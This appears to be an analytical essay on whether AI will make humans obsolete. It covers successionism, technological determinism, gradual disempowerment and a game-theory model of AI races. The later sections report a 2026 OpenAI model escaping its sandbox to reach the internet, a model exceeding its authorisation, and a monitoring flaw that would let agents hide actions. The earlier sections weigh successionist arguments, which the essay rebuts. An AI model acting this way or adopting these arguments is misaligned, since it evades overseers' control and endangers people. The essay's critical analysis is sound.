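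OpenAI's leaders now say they don't want to replace everyone. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect people to keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. But avoiding "entirely" automating everything would still allow a lot of automation. One of the document's three goals is an automated AI researcher, and they think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They also don't say how many people would be paid to decide what is worth doing, and a company with a thousand employees may need only a few of them for that.

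Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, adds that governments "may need to consider new economic models" if everyone is to share in the gains. But he doesn't believe AI will cause a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Mint's *Incoming* (2026). He seems to regard mass unemployment as a risk rather than something he expects. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds the new principles more conciliatory and more political than the 2018 charter. That difference is a reason to be careful with both documents, since companies write them partly to reassure people.

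Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, comes closer to accepting displacement as a foreseen effect. On his company's website, he promises AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it". But in February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would do most professional tasks at a human level (Fortune, 2026). TechRadar quotes him as saying that most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months".

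Both statements can be sincere, because a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts may find something better to do. But the company that makes a tool doesn't decide how many people will use it. Unless customers want a lot more of the work, a product that helps some accountants will put others out of a job, as with the surveyors and their machine-drafted reports.

Mint reports that Christopher Olah of Anthropic has warned of "large-scale" job displacement, and his colleague Dario Amodei has made similar forecasts. The company continues to build the AI systems that could cause it. To the extent that the two men believe their forecasts, they are accepting displacement rather than just risking it. Amodei disclaims any certainty, so "risking" is probably the fairer word for him.

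Obsolescence could also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose every accountancy firm in a city stops training new accountants because a machine does trainees' work more cheaply, and each firm expects to hire experienced accountants from the others when it needs them. In twenty years there may be no experienced accountants to hire, which none of the firms wanted. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge such pressures, writing that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

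Companies that could all profit from replacing workers may act alike without a secret plan. When flour becomes more expensive, every baker in town may raise prices the next morning without having spoken to the others. The shared incentive would produce much the same behaviour with or without a plan, so we can't infer a plan from either. Showing that there was one would take evidence like the Phoebus fines, and none has come to light about human obsolescence. The public record does show that one company openly wants to automate all work, and that several want to surpass people at most of it and say they hope people will fare well.

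### The people who would welcome replacement

*Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its best-known image comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as our offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, as aged parents do. He didn't think this was sad, and later described the machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

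Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, says that "we should not resist" the succession of humans by AI, partly because he thinks it is inevitable, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to stop digital minds from taking over. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

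Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for a *worthy successor*, an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told her that humans should merge with AI and that only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said that because machines had learned from human writing, the human spirit would live on in them even if humans didn't, and that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that.

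Samuel thinks the view is becoming highly influential, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event. But attendance is weak evidence of what people believe, and even weaker evidence of what their employers are trying to do. Samuel attended and disagreed with nearly everyone, and Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should be a tool for people. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Landymore, describes some of the same camp, which a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price named the "cheerful apocalyptics". The word "secretly" in Landymore's title seems wrong, since these people give keynote speeches about their view.

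### The argument for a worthy successor

At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If another torch could carry the flame much further, he asked, why should we insist on this one? The argument behind the image runs roughly like this:

1. What is valuable in the world is minds and their experiences, not the species they belong to.
2. AI systems could have more experiences than people will ever have, and better ones.
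3. A future with more of what is valuable is better than a future with less.
4. So a future in which AI takes our place could be better than one in which we carry on.
5. So we should help it to take our place, or at least not stand in its way.

The first premise has respectable support from philosophers who base moral status on sentience or personality, and the second is hard to rule out. But the argument includes no reason why AI would have to take our place. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so machines that left us the Sun would give up about a hundred-billionth of the galaxy. By the argument's own measure, then, getting rid of people would improve the future by almost nothing.

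A strict successionist could answer that a hundred-billionth of something enormous is still a great many happy minds, or that people who stayed in charge would never let AI spread. The second answer is better, but it is an argument for giving up control, not for extinction. Successionists tend to conflate the two, although a species can lose control of its future without dying out.

### Whether anyone would be home

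If humanity's successors were machines that felt nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain nothing valuable under the first premise, even if they proved theorems. Nobody knows how to tell whether such a system feels anything, so on Faggella's own values, replacement could be the worst thing that ever happened.

He can reply that a successor without experiences wouldn't be a worthy one, so the objection concerns when to hand over, not whether to. That is fair, but much then depends on whether the successor has experiences. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a successor's future is worth 1,000 if the successor has experiences and nothing if it doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that it does, the expected value of replacing people is $1{,}000p$, which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is above one in a thousand. Someone who decided by expected value alone would go ahead at $p = 0.01$, accepting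 a 99% chance that nobody would be left to experience anything.

Even that person has a strong reason to wait. If the future could last a billion years, a century spent studying machine consciousness would take up only a ten-millionth of it, while a wrong handover could probably never be reversed. An argument for hurrying would need some other basis, such as a fear that humanity is about to destroy itself anyway. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that a worthy successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable. It rejects only the idea that we should choose a successor because it would be better than us.

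What a machine says about its feelings wouldn't settle whether it has any, since a system that learned from human writing can describe feelings either way. A model can also get better at persuading people without getting better at moral philosophy. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warns that some personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want that model to run the future.

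### Whether replacement would wrong people

The third premise compares whole futures by how much value they contain, so it leaves out what we owe to the people who are already here. For example, a landlord who killed a gloomy tenant and let the flat to a cheerful one would increase the happiness in the building, but he would have committed murder.

A good successionist reply is that nobody needs to be killed. People might have fewer children over several centuries until there were none, while the machines looked after the last of them kindly. If every couple chose this freely, it would be hard to name anyone who was wronged. But most people want their children and grandchildren to inherit the world, and Kulveit argues that the main ways to overcome this preference are force and trickery. The comparison with children doesn't help either, because an engineer who thinks of his model as a child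 may leave it his own property but not other people's.

*Alignment and succession* makes a different point by imagining a forest where the trees grow handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, and nothing bites or attacks anyone. Such a forest would be wonderful, but it doesn't follow that we should dig up existing forests to make room for it. People value particular things that exist, and they don't usually think something better would make up for losing them. Someone might feel the same way about humanity even if everyone alive had consented to its end.

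### Partiality to human beings

Page's charge of speciesism suggests that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism. Bernard Williams defended the preference in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. We judge what matters from our own point of view, and from there the fact that someone is human is an ordinary reason to help her. He thought racism was different because racists rarely gave skin colour alone as their reason, but made false claims about intelligence or character to support it.

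Williams then imagined fair-minded, far-sighted and kind aliens who study our history and conclude that things in this part of the universe won't improve until they remove us. If the only question were how much good the future contained, we might have to agree and help them. Williams thought the right question at that point was "Which side are you on?"

Samuel similarly writes that value is always value *to someone*, and that we are valuable to us. A successionist can accept this and point out that a worthy successor would also be someone, whose life was valuable to it. So her point rules out appeals to what is valuable to the cosmos, but it doesn't show that humans should prevail over a successor.

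Peter Singer objected that people also ask which side you are on in ethnic conflicts, usually to stop anyone from thinking. This is a serious problem for Williams if his argument would let us treat outsiders however we liked. But partiality can have limits. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's food. Similarly, we could refuse to create our replacements without wronging any of them, because they don't exist yet. If they did exist and could suffer, being on the human side wouldn't excuse cruelty to them.

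*Why I am not a successionist* defends partiality of about this kind. It argues for preferring a future in which our actual descendants spread slowly across the planets to one in which AI does so faster and produces more welfare. It also discusses the objection that if we are glad apes evolved into us, we should be equally glad of a faster, simulated version of the same process that ended in AI. Perhaps we should, but each generation of those apes left the world to its own young, and none of them had to decide anything. Being glad of how something turned out also doesn't commit us to doing it again. For example, most Europeans have invaders among their ancestors but would still oppose an invasion.

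### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why people come to believe in successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the argument that it may be dangerous but also want to think of themselves as good, and holding both thoughts is uncomfortable. He adds other sources of discomfort, such as sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and the habit of assuming that progress is good.

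An idea that relieves all this discomfort at once has an advantage. Kulveit thinks people are, in effect, searching for a story in which those who work on AI are heroes, history is on their side, and the future will be good. Nobody has to design such a story, because people combine ideas they already have, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism and the image of machines as our children, and repeat the combinations that bring the most relief. Less drastic beliefs can also relieve the discomfort, including the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

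Kulveit's account is plausible but includes no measurements. One could test it by comparing people who work on AI with people who know just as much about the risks but work on something else. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among those who work on AI.

Even a successful test wouldn't refute successionism, because people can believe a true thing for a comforting reason. A patient may believe her lump is harmless because she can't bear the alternative, and a biopsy may then show that she was right. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons in a separate appendix. Someone could also use the same method against his side by arguing that people enjoy fearing AI because it makes them one of the few who see what is coming. The account does weaken the argument from popularity, because if engineers have a motive to find successionism attractive,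 its appeal to some of them is poor evidence that it is true.

### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) presents the most detailed alternative from inside a large company. Suleyman wants systems that are far better than people in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, but have limited autonomy and stay under human control. He says that such AI should "support and grow human roles, not take them away", and that humans matter more than AI. He also says that we should reject any technology that fails to make people's lives better.

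His main example shows how hard it is to keep to this. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the real gap is presumably smaller. But a system that really was so much better would reduce the need for diagnosticians, even if its makers cared only about patients. Despite being narrow, it could make diagnosticians' skill obsolete as thoroughly as a general system could.

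A reader in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, has the opposite worry, that if "humans matter more than AI" became a blanket rule, companies could use it to dismiss every question about how they treat digital minds. Suleyman could answer that people come first but other things still count, much as a hospital can put its patients first without mistreating its laboratory animals.

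Kulveit suggests postponing the decision. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover after long reflection. Waiting would preserve a choice that replacement would permanently remove, but only if somebody can stop the replacement in the meantime.

Suleyman acknowledges that this would be hard. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that a system smarter than us is safe, so by his own account anyone who builds one is taking a risk on everyone else's behalf. He also describes a "collective action problem", in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than the kind he wants. A company that kept its systems narrow and obedient could then lose customers to one that didn't.

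## Is human obsolescence inevitable?

If cautious companies lose customers to reckless ones, it may not matter much what any of them wants. Many people conclude that human obsolescence is coming whatever anyone intends. That conclusion bundles together four predictions:

1. Somebody will invent machines that can do all human work.
2. Firms and governments will use them wherever it pays.
3. Human labour will then be worth next to nothing.
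4. People will then lose control of their future.

Each of these could come true without the next. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Some parents would surely pay for the procedure, but a court sent him to prison and clinics didn't adopt it. Firms could use machines wherever it was profitable and still need people, if computing power stayed too scarce for machines to do everything. People can also keep power without selling their labour. Most Victorian landowners did no paid work, yet they dominated Parliament.

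Anyone who calls the whole sequence inevitable has to be almost certain of every step. Someone who gives the four predictions probabilities of 95%, 80%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones have come true, should put the whole sequence at about 23%. The total risk of losing control would be higher, because people could lose it in other ways, for instance to a system that was good at breaking into computers long before it could do manual work such as plumbing.

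In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", but also says that belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling. These views are compatible because the arrival of powerful AI could be inevitable even if what happens to people afterwards is not.

### A stream running into a valley

The founders of Mechanize think we have very little control over either. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay the water. This is technological determinism in a strong form, and their argument for it has five steps:

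1. Once the groundwork for a technology exists, somebody soon invents it.
2. Societies that face the same problems arrive at the same solutions.
3. Attempts to suppress a technology fail if it offers a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute.
4. Machines that replace workers entirely offer such an advantage over tools that assist them.
5. So full automation will come.

They support the first step by pointing out that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to follow this pattern. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years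 later.

These cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal doesn't stop an invention. Without Bell, we would still have telephones. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to make cheap aluminium, so their case doesn't show what happens when most of the people who could invent something decide not to. Barnett and colleagues also chose their examples from inventions that did happen, and a possible invention can take a long time to arrive. Wheeled suitcases, for example, became common only in the 1970s, although people had owned wheels and luggage for thousands of years.

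The second step draws on the Spanish arrival in Mexico in 1519. Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years, yet Cortés found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations developed.

Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the wheel is a counterexample. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. Historians often attribute this to a lack of animals to pull them, but Drago points out that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again for well over a thousand years.

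A determinist can answer that everyone has wheels now. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since any technology missing today might still appear later. A determinist who gives this answer also concedes that societies can adopt a technology centuries apart. That timing may matter more to the people alive than whether everyone eventually adopts it. It mattered to the Aztecs, for example, that the Spanish already had steel and gunpowder.

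### Nuclear power, cloning and delay

One objection to Mechanize's argument is that people have stopped some technologies. The United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do much the same job for a similar price. They think the real test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and were built by many countries despite efforts to stop them.

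When a technology has a good substitute, countries can choose whether to use it. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last three in April 2023, even though reactors work the same way in both countries and their economies are similar. If AI tools that assist workers could become a good substitute for machines that replace them, countries could choose between those too. Barnett and colleagues deny that countries could have this choice. Their argument depends on the claim that replacing workers is far more useful than assisting them, which the history of other technologies can't establish.

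Nuclear weapons also support the case for inevitability less well than its proponents suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Nuclear weapons do show that a technology this powerful is hard to abolish. But treaties, threats and fear have kept most countries from acquiring them, and have kept every country that has them from using them in war since 1945.

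Barnett and colleagues begin by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose. They admit that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows their claim. They end by saying that we can't forgo technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago notices the change, and worries that any technology people manage to refuse will then count as one that wasn't advantageous enough. Barnett and colleagues could avoid this problem by saying in advance which technologies qualify.

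The other failures they mention are censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting machinery, and American limits on encryption software in the 1990s. In each case, small groups could cheaply copy what was restricted. Training the most capable AI models takes huge data centres full of advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. That makes AI training easier to monitor than a hidden printing press. But a trained model is a file, and someone who steals it can copy it as easily as encryption software.

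Barnett and colleagues also concede that "delaying or regulating" the use of a technology may be possible. This is a large concession, because a thirty-year delay would take a worker who is forty today to retirement, let children choose their training with better information, and give a public fund that earned 5% a year time to more than quadruple. The founders say that delay would be a mistake because automation could bring medical cures, and some people would indeed die waiting for them. But this objection makes sense only if we can choose whether to delay.

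Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, has also made a less certain prediction about wages than the essay makes about automation. In an earlier article, which Drago quotes, he puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

### Choosing the direction

Drago's main example of people changing the course of a technology is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar panels and wind turbines long before these could compete with coal, and mass production then made them cheap. He wants the same for AI that assists people. His suggestions include models that act for one person and learn what she knows about her own trade, cheap models that small firms can run themselves, and powerful tools limited to narrow fields. (He co-founded a company that builds the first of these.)

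The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a solar farm sells the same electricity as a coal plant without needing coal, while a worker with an AI assistant still needs her wage. Together they have to produce enough extra value, compared with a machine alone, to cover that wage. Drago thinks her private knowledge might be enough for a long time, but says he can't guarantee it. He also warns that people who have lost their wages can't buy tools, so assistive AI has to become competitive before too many people lose theirs.

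He also argues that Mechanize wouldn't need to persuade engineers to join if automation were inevitable. This argument is weaker, since someone who is sure automation is coming may still want to take part in it, and the founders say they want to speed it up.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more broadly in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people can usually develop the same body of knowledge in several directions, and that the direction depends on who has power and what they regard as progress. British output grew for decades after the first cotton mills opened, but most workers' pay barely rose. Pay grew strongly only from around the mid-nineteenth century. By then, railways and other new industries needed workers with new skills, and workers were beginning to win the right to organise and vote. Machines became steadily more productive throughout, so their productivity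 alone can't explain the later rise in pay.

Taxes also affect which machines are profitable to use. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed income from labour at 25% or more but, after the reforms of 2017, taxed income from equipment and software at only about 5%. Congress set those rates and could change them. Suppose a worker wants $40,000 after tax to do a job, and the owner of a machine wants $48,000 after tax. At those rates an employer has to pay about $53,300 for the worker and $50,500 for the machine, so the employer chooses the machine even though the worker would have accepted less after tax.

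After the Second World War, American engineers could automate machine tools in two ways. In one, a skilled machinist made a part once and the machine repeated his movements. In the other, an engineer in an office wrote instructions for the machine. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argues that the second method won largely because the Air Force paid for it and managers wanted control of the shop floor. But the second method could also cut the complicated shapes that aircraft needed, so efficiency may explain more than he allows.

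Cases like these show that people can choose between human and machine work when the costs are fairly close, but not that they could keep choosing human work if machines became vastly cheaper. In the tax example, if the machine's owner would do the work for $400, no ordinary tax would save the worker's job. A law could still reserve the job for people, as some countries might do for judges, but customers or voters would have to keep paying the extra cost.

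### Sutton on intelligence and power

Richard Sutton's argument concerns control more than wages. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, Sutton gave four reasons why he thinks succession by AI is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation represents all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
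4. Over time, the most intelligent things around are bound to gain resources and power.

No world government exists today to call a halt on everyone's behalf, but separate governments can still make agreements. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Agreement was easier because substitutes for those chemicals were available, so the example is encouraging rather than conclusive. It does show that people can act together without a single authority or a shared view of how the world should be run.

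The argument depends mostly on the claim that intelligence brings power, which Sutton doesn't defend in the interview. Among people, the connection is real but loose. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared Swedish chief executives with other men using tests from military service, and found that the typical head of a large company was only in about the top sixth of the population for cognitive ability. Jay Zagorsky found in 2007 that Americans with higher test scores earned more but weren't detectably wealthier after he allowed for other differences. Inheritance, ambition, luck, official position and the loyalty of other people matter too.

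Sutton could reply that these are differences within one species, and that a better comparison is between people and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on us. But people gained that power by building on one another's discoveries and working together in large numbers, not by individual cleverness alone. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems with objects and quantities, but the children did about twice as well on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else.

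This supports Sutton's argument in one way, since machines can share what they learn much faster than we can. It also shows that an intelligent system would need to pursue its own goals over long periods and get money, equipment or allies, and that the people who had those things would have to be unable or unwilling to keep them. Most ambitious goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a system might seek them without wanting power for its own sake. Law and ownership would still be obstacles, because at present a machine can't own the building it runs in. But people may remove those obstacles themselves by handing more and more decisions to systems that make them well.

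Sutton's conclusion is also milder than it sounds. He predicts succession to either AI or "augmented humans", and if people with better minds ran the world, humanity would have changed rather than lost control. He says outcomes could be good or bad, and any change should be voluntary. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind to expect. Even if some succession is coming, we would still have to decide how to respond.

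### How people could lose control without a takeover

Sutton's argument doesn't require a machine to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, explains how people might lose power in small steps without anybody intending it. The paper observes that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, by voting or by refusing to buy things. The systems also can't run without people, so they have had to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. If machines take over people's roles, the second reason disappears, and the steering may weaken with it.

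Household spending makes up about two-thirds of the American economy, so firms compete mainly to give households what they want. If machines did most of the work and people's share of income shrank, more of the economy would consist of automated businesses selling chips, power and services to each other. If households' share of spending fell to 5%, a firm that ignored them would lose only a twentieth of the market.

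Stories and beliefs used to depend on people to invent them and pass them on, and a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. Once machines write much of what people read, choose what they see next and keep them company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit other machines, whether or not they benefit people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state that could do without all three would listen to citizens less, a concern also found in the theory of the intelligence curse.

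People normally use one of three systems, the economy, culture and the state, to correct another. They vote for laws that restrain companies, or write books that bring down governments. Kulveit and colleagues think this may fail if all three drift away from human interests at once. Automated firms could pay for lobbying, the lobbying could loosen the laws, and machine-made culture could persuade voters that all was well. Each decision along the way might look sensible, such as a ministry replacing its slowest department with a system that answers letters the same day.

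The theory may overstate how much being needed protects people. Slave owners depended on their slaves and treated them appallingly, while many pensioners live well although no employer needs them. Being needed probably helps, but it is not enough on its own and not always necessary.

Another objection is that AI systems might be honest advisers. If every voter could ask a reliable machine whether a policy was slowly weakening her, the drift would be easier to notice than it is today. But people who notice it might still be unable to stop it. A company director may learn from her AI adviser that the world would be better off if firms kept people in charge, but that her own firm will go bankrupt if it does so alone.

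Emergencies also draw attention away from gradual change. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture he gave while working at OpenAI, Dean Ball (2026) expects much AI policy to emerge from overlapping urgent problems, such as the serious software flaws that AI systems found this autumn. A slow loss of influence would never be the most urgent problem on any given day.

### A race that nobody wants

The company director's problem can be modelled as a choice facing two AI companies, each of which can *pace* its work, so that safety measures keep up, or *race*. Each outcome is scored by how good it is for each company, with the first company's score listed first.

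| | Second company paces | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First company races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second company paces, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to the second company. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

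The race wasn't inevitable, even though neither company could have stopped it alone. The two could have avoided it together, and so could anyone able to change what each choice is worth. Suppose an inspector checks both companies and takes 2 away from any that races. Pacing is then the better choice whatever the other company does. If the other company paces, racing is worth 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for pacing. If the other company races, racing is worth 0 and pacing is worth 1.

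The penalty works only if cheating is likely enough to be detected. Racing brings an advantage of 1 in either case, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. The inspector must therefore catch more than half of all cheats if the penalty is 2, or more than a fifth if it is 5.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly may not need an inspector. A company that races today gains 1, but its rival may respond by racing from then on, and the first company then loses 1 in every later round. Racing is therefore not worthwhile for a company that expects more than one later round. But a company that thinks the first superintelligence will end the competition expects no later rounds, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it.

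The numbers may also be wrong for the contest between the United States and China. Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily overtake American ones that slowed down, though many people assume they would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely, for example by training on the output of American models. If American companies held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases might not reduce it at all.

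In the game, the country that paces alone might get 2.5 instead of 1. It would then do better by pacing than by racing, even if its rival raced. The estimate is uncertain, and it doesn't help a single American company much, because its closest American rivals aren't half a year behind.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes almost the same game, in which every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

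By September their employers had taken a stronger position. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday.

OpenAI soon had to decide how much delay it would accept. It paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at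 most 11 days.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the best evidence of the year against the idea that companies will sell whatever they can build. It isn't conclusive, because a model that exceeds its instructions could cost its maker more in lawsuits than it brings in.

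Anthropic made the longest delay, and no incident forced it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. Six weeks is also less than a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead.

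These decisions show that competition does not make all restraint impossible. They are poor evidence that restraint can last, since each was short or applied to a single model. None was meant to protect people's jobs. The companies were worried about losing control of their systems, but a system fully under control could still make its users' labour worthless.

None of the companies proposes to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract the best staff and their rivals copy them. In the game, this would increase the reward for pacing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence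 to lead by example, which gives the others a reason to race too. Amodei acknowledges the tension and says that being ahead also speeds up the field.

On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to UA.News, the proposal would require a company to show that its safeguards work at one level of capability before it moves up to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. But Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that companies calculate this differently, so outsiders would struggle to compare them.

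Verification is a problem even for past pauses. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators hadn't verified this.

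AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The suspicion of collusion has some basis, because each generation of models costs far more than the last and a joint slowdown could save the companies a great deal of money. A government rule would avoid this legal problem and apply to companies that never agreed to slow down.

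Amodei wants such a law. His proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor and let regulators block the training or use of models without adequate safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This would be close to the verified penalty in the game, at least inside the United States.

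US President Donald Trump has so far refused to impose a slowdown. In September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A few days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Auditors can tell a company that its rival is racing, but if the rival faces no penalty for racing, that knowledge mainly gives the company a reason to race too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to companies on both sides of any such race, also rejects the case for slowing down.

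Anthropic's next decision is due in January, when it must judge whether its security is good enough to begin training. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it isn't, but its competitors have no legal duty to wait.
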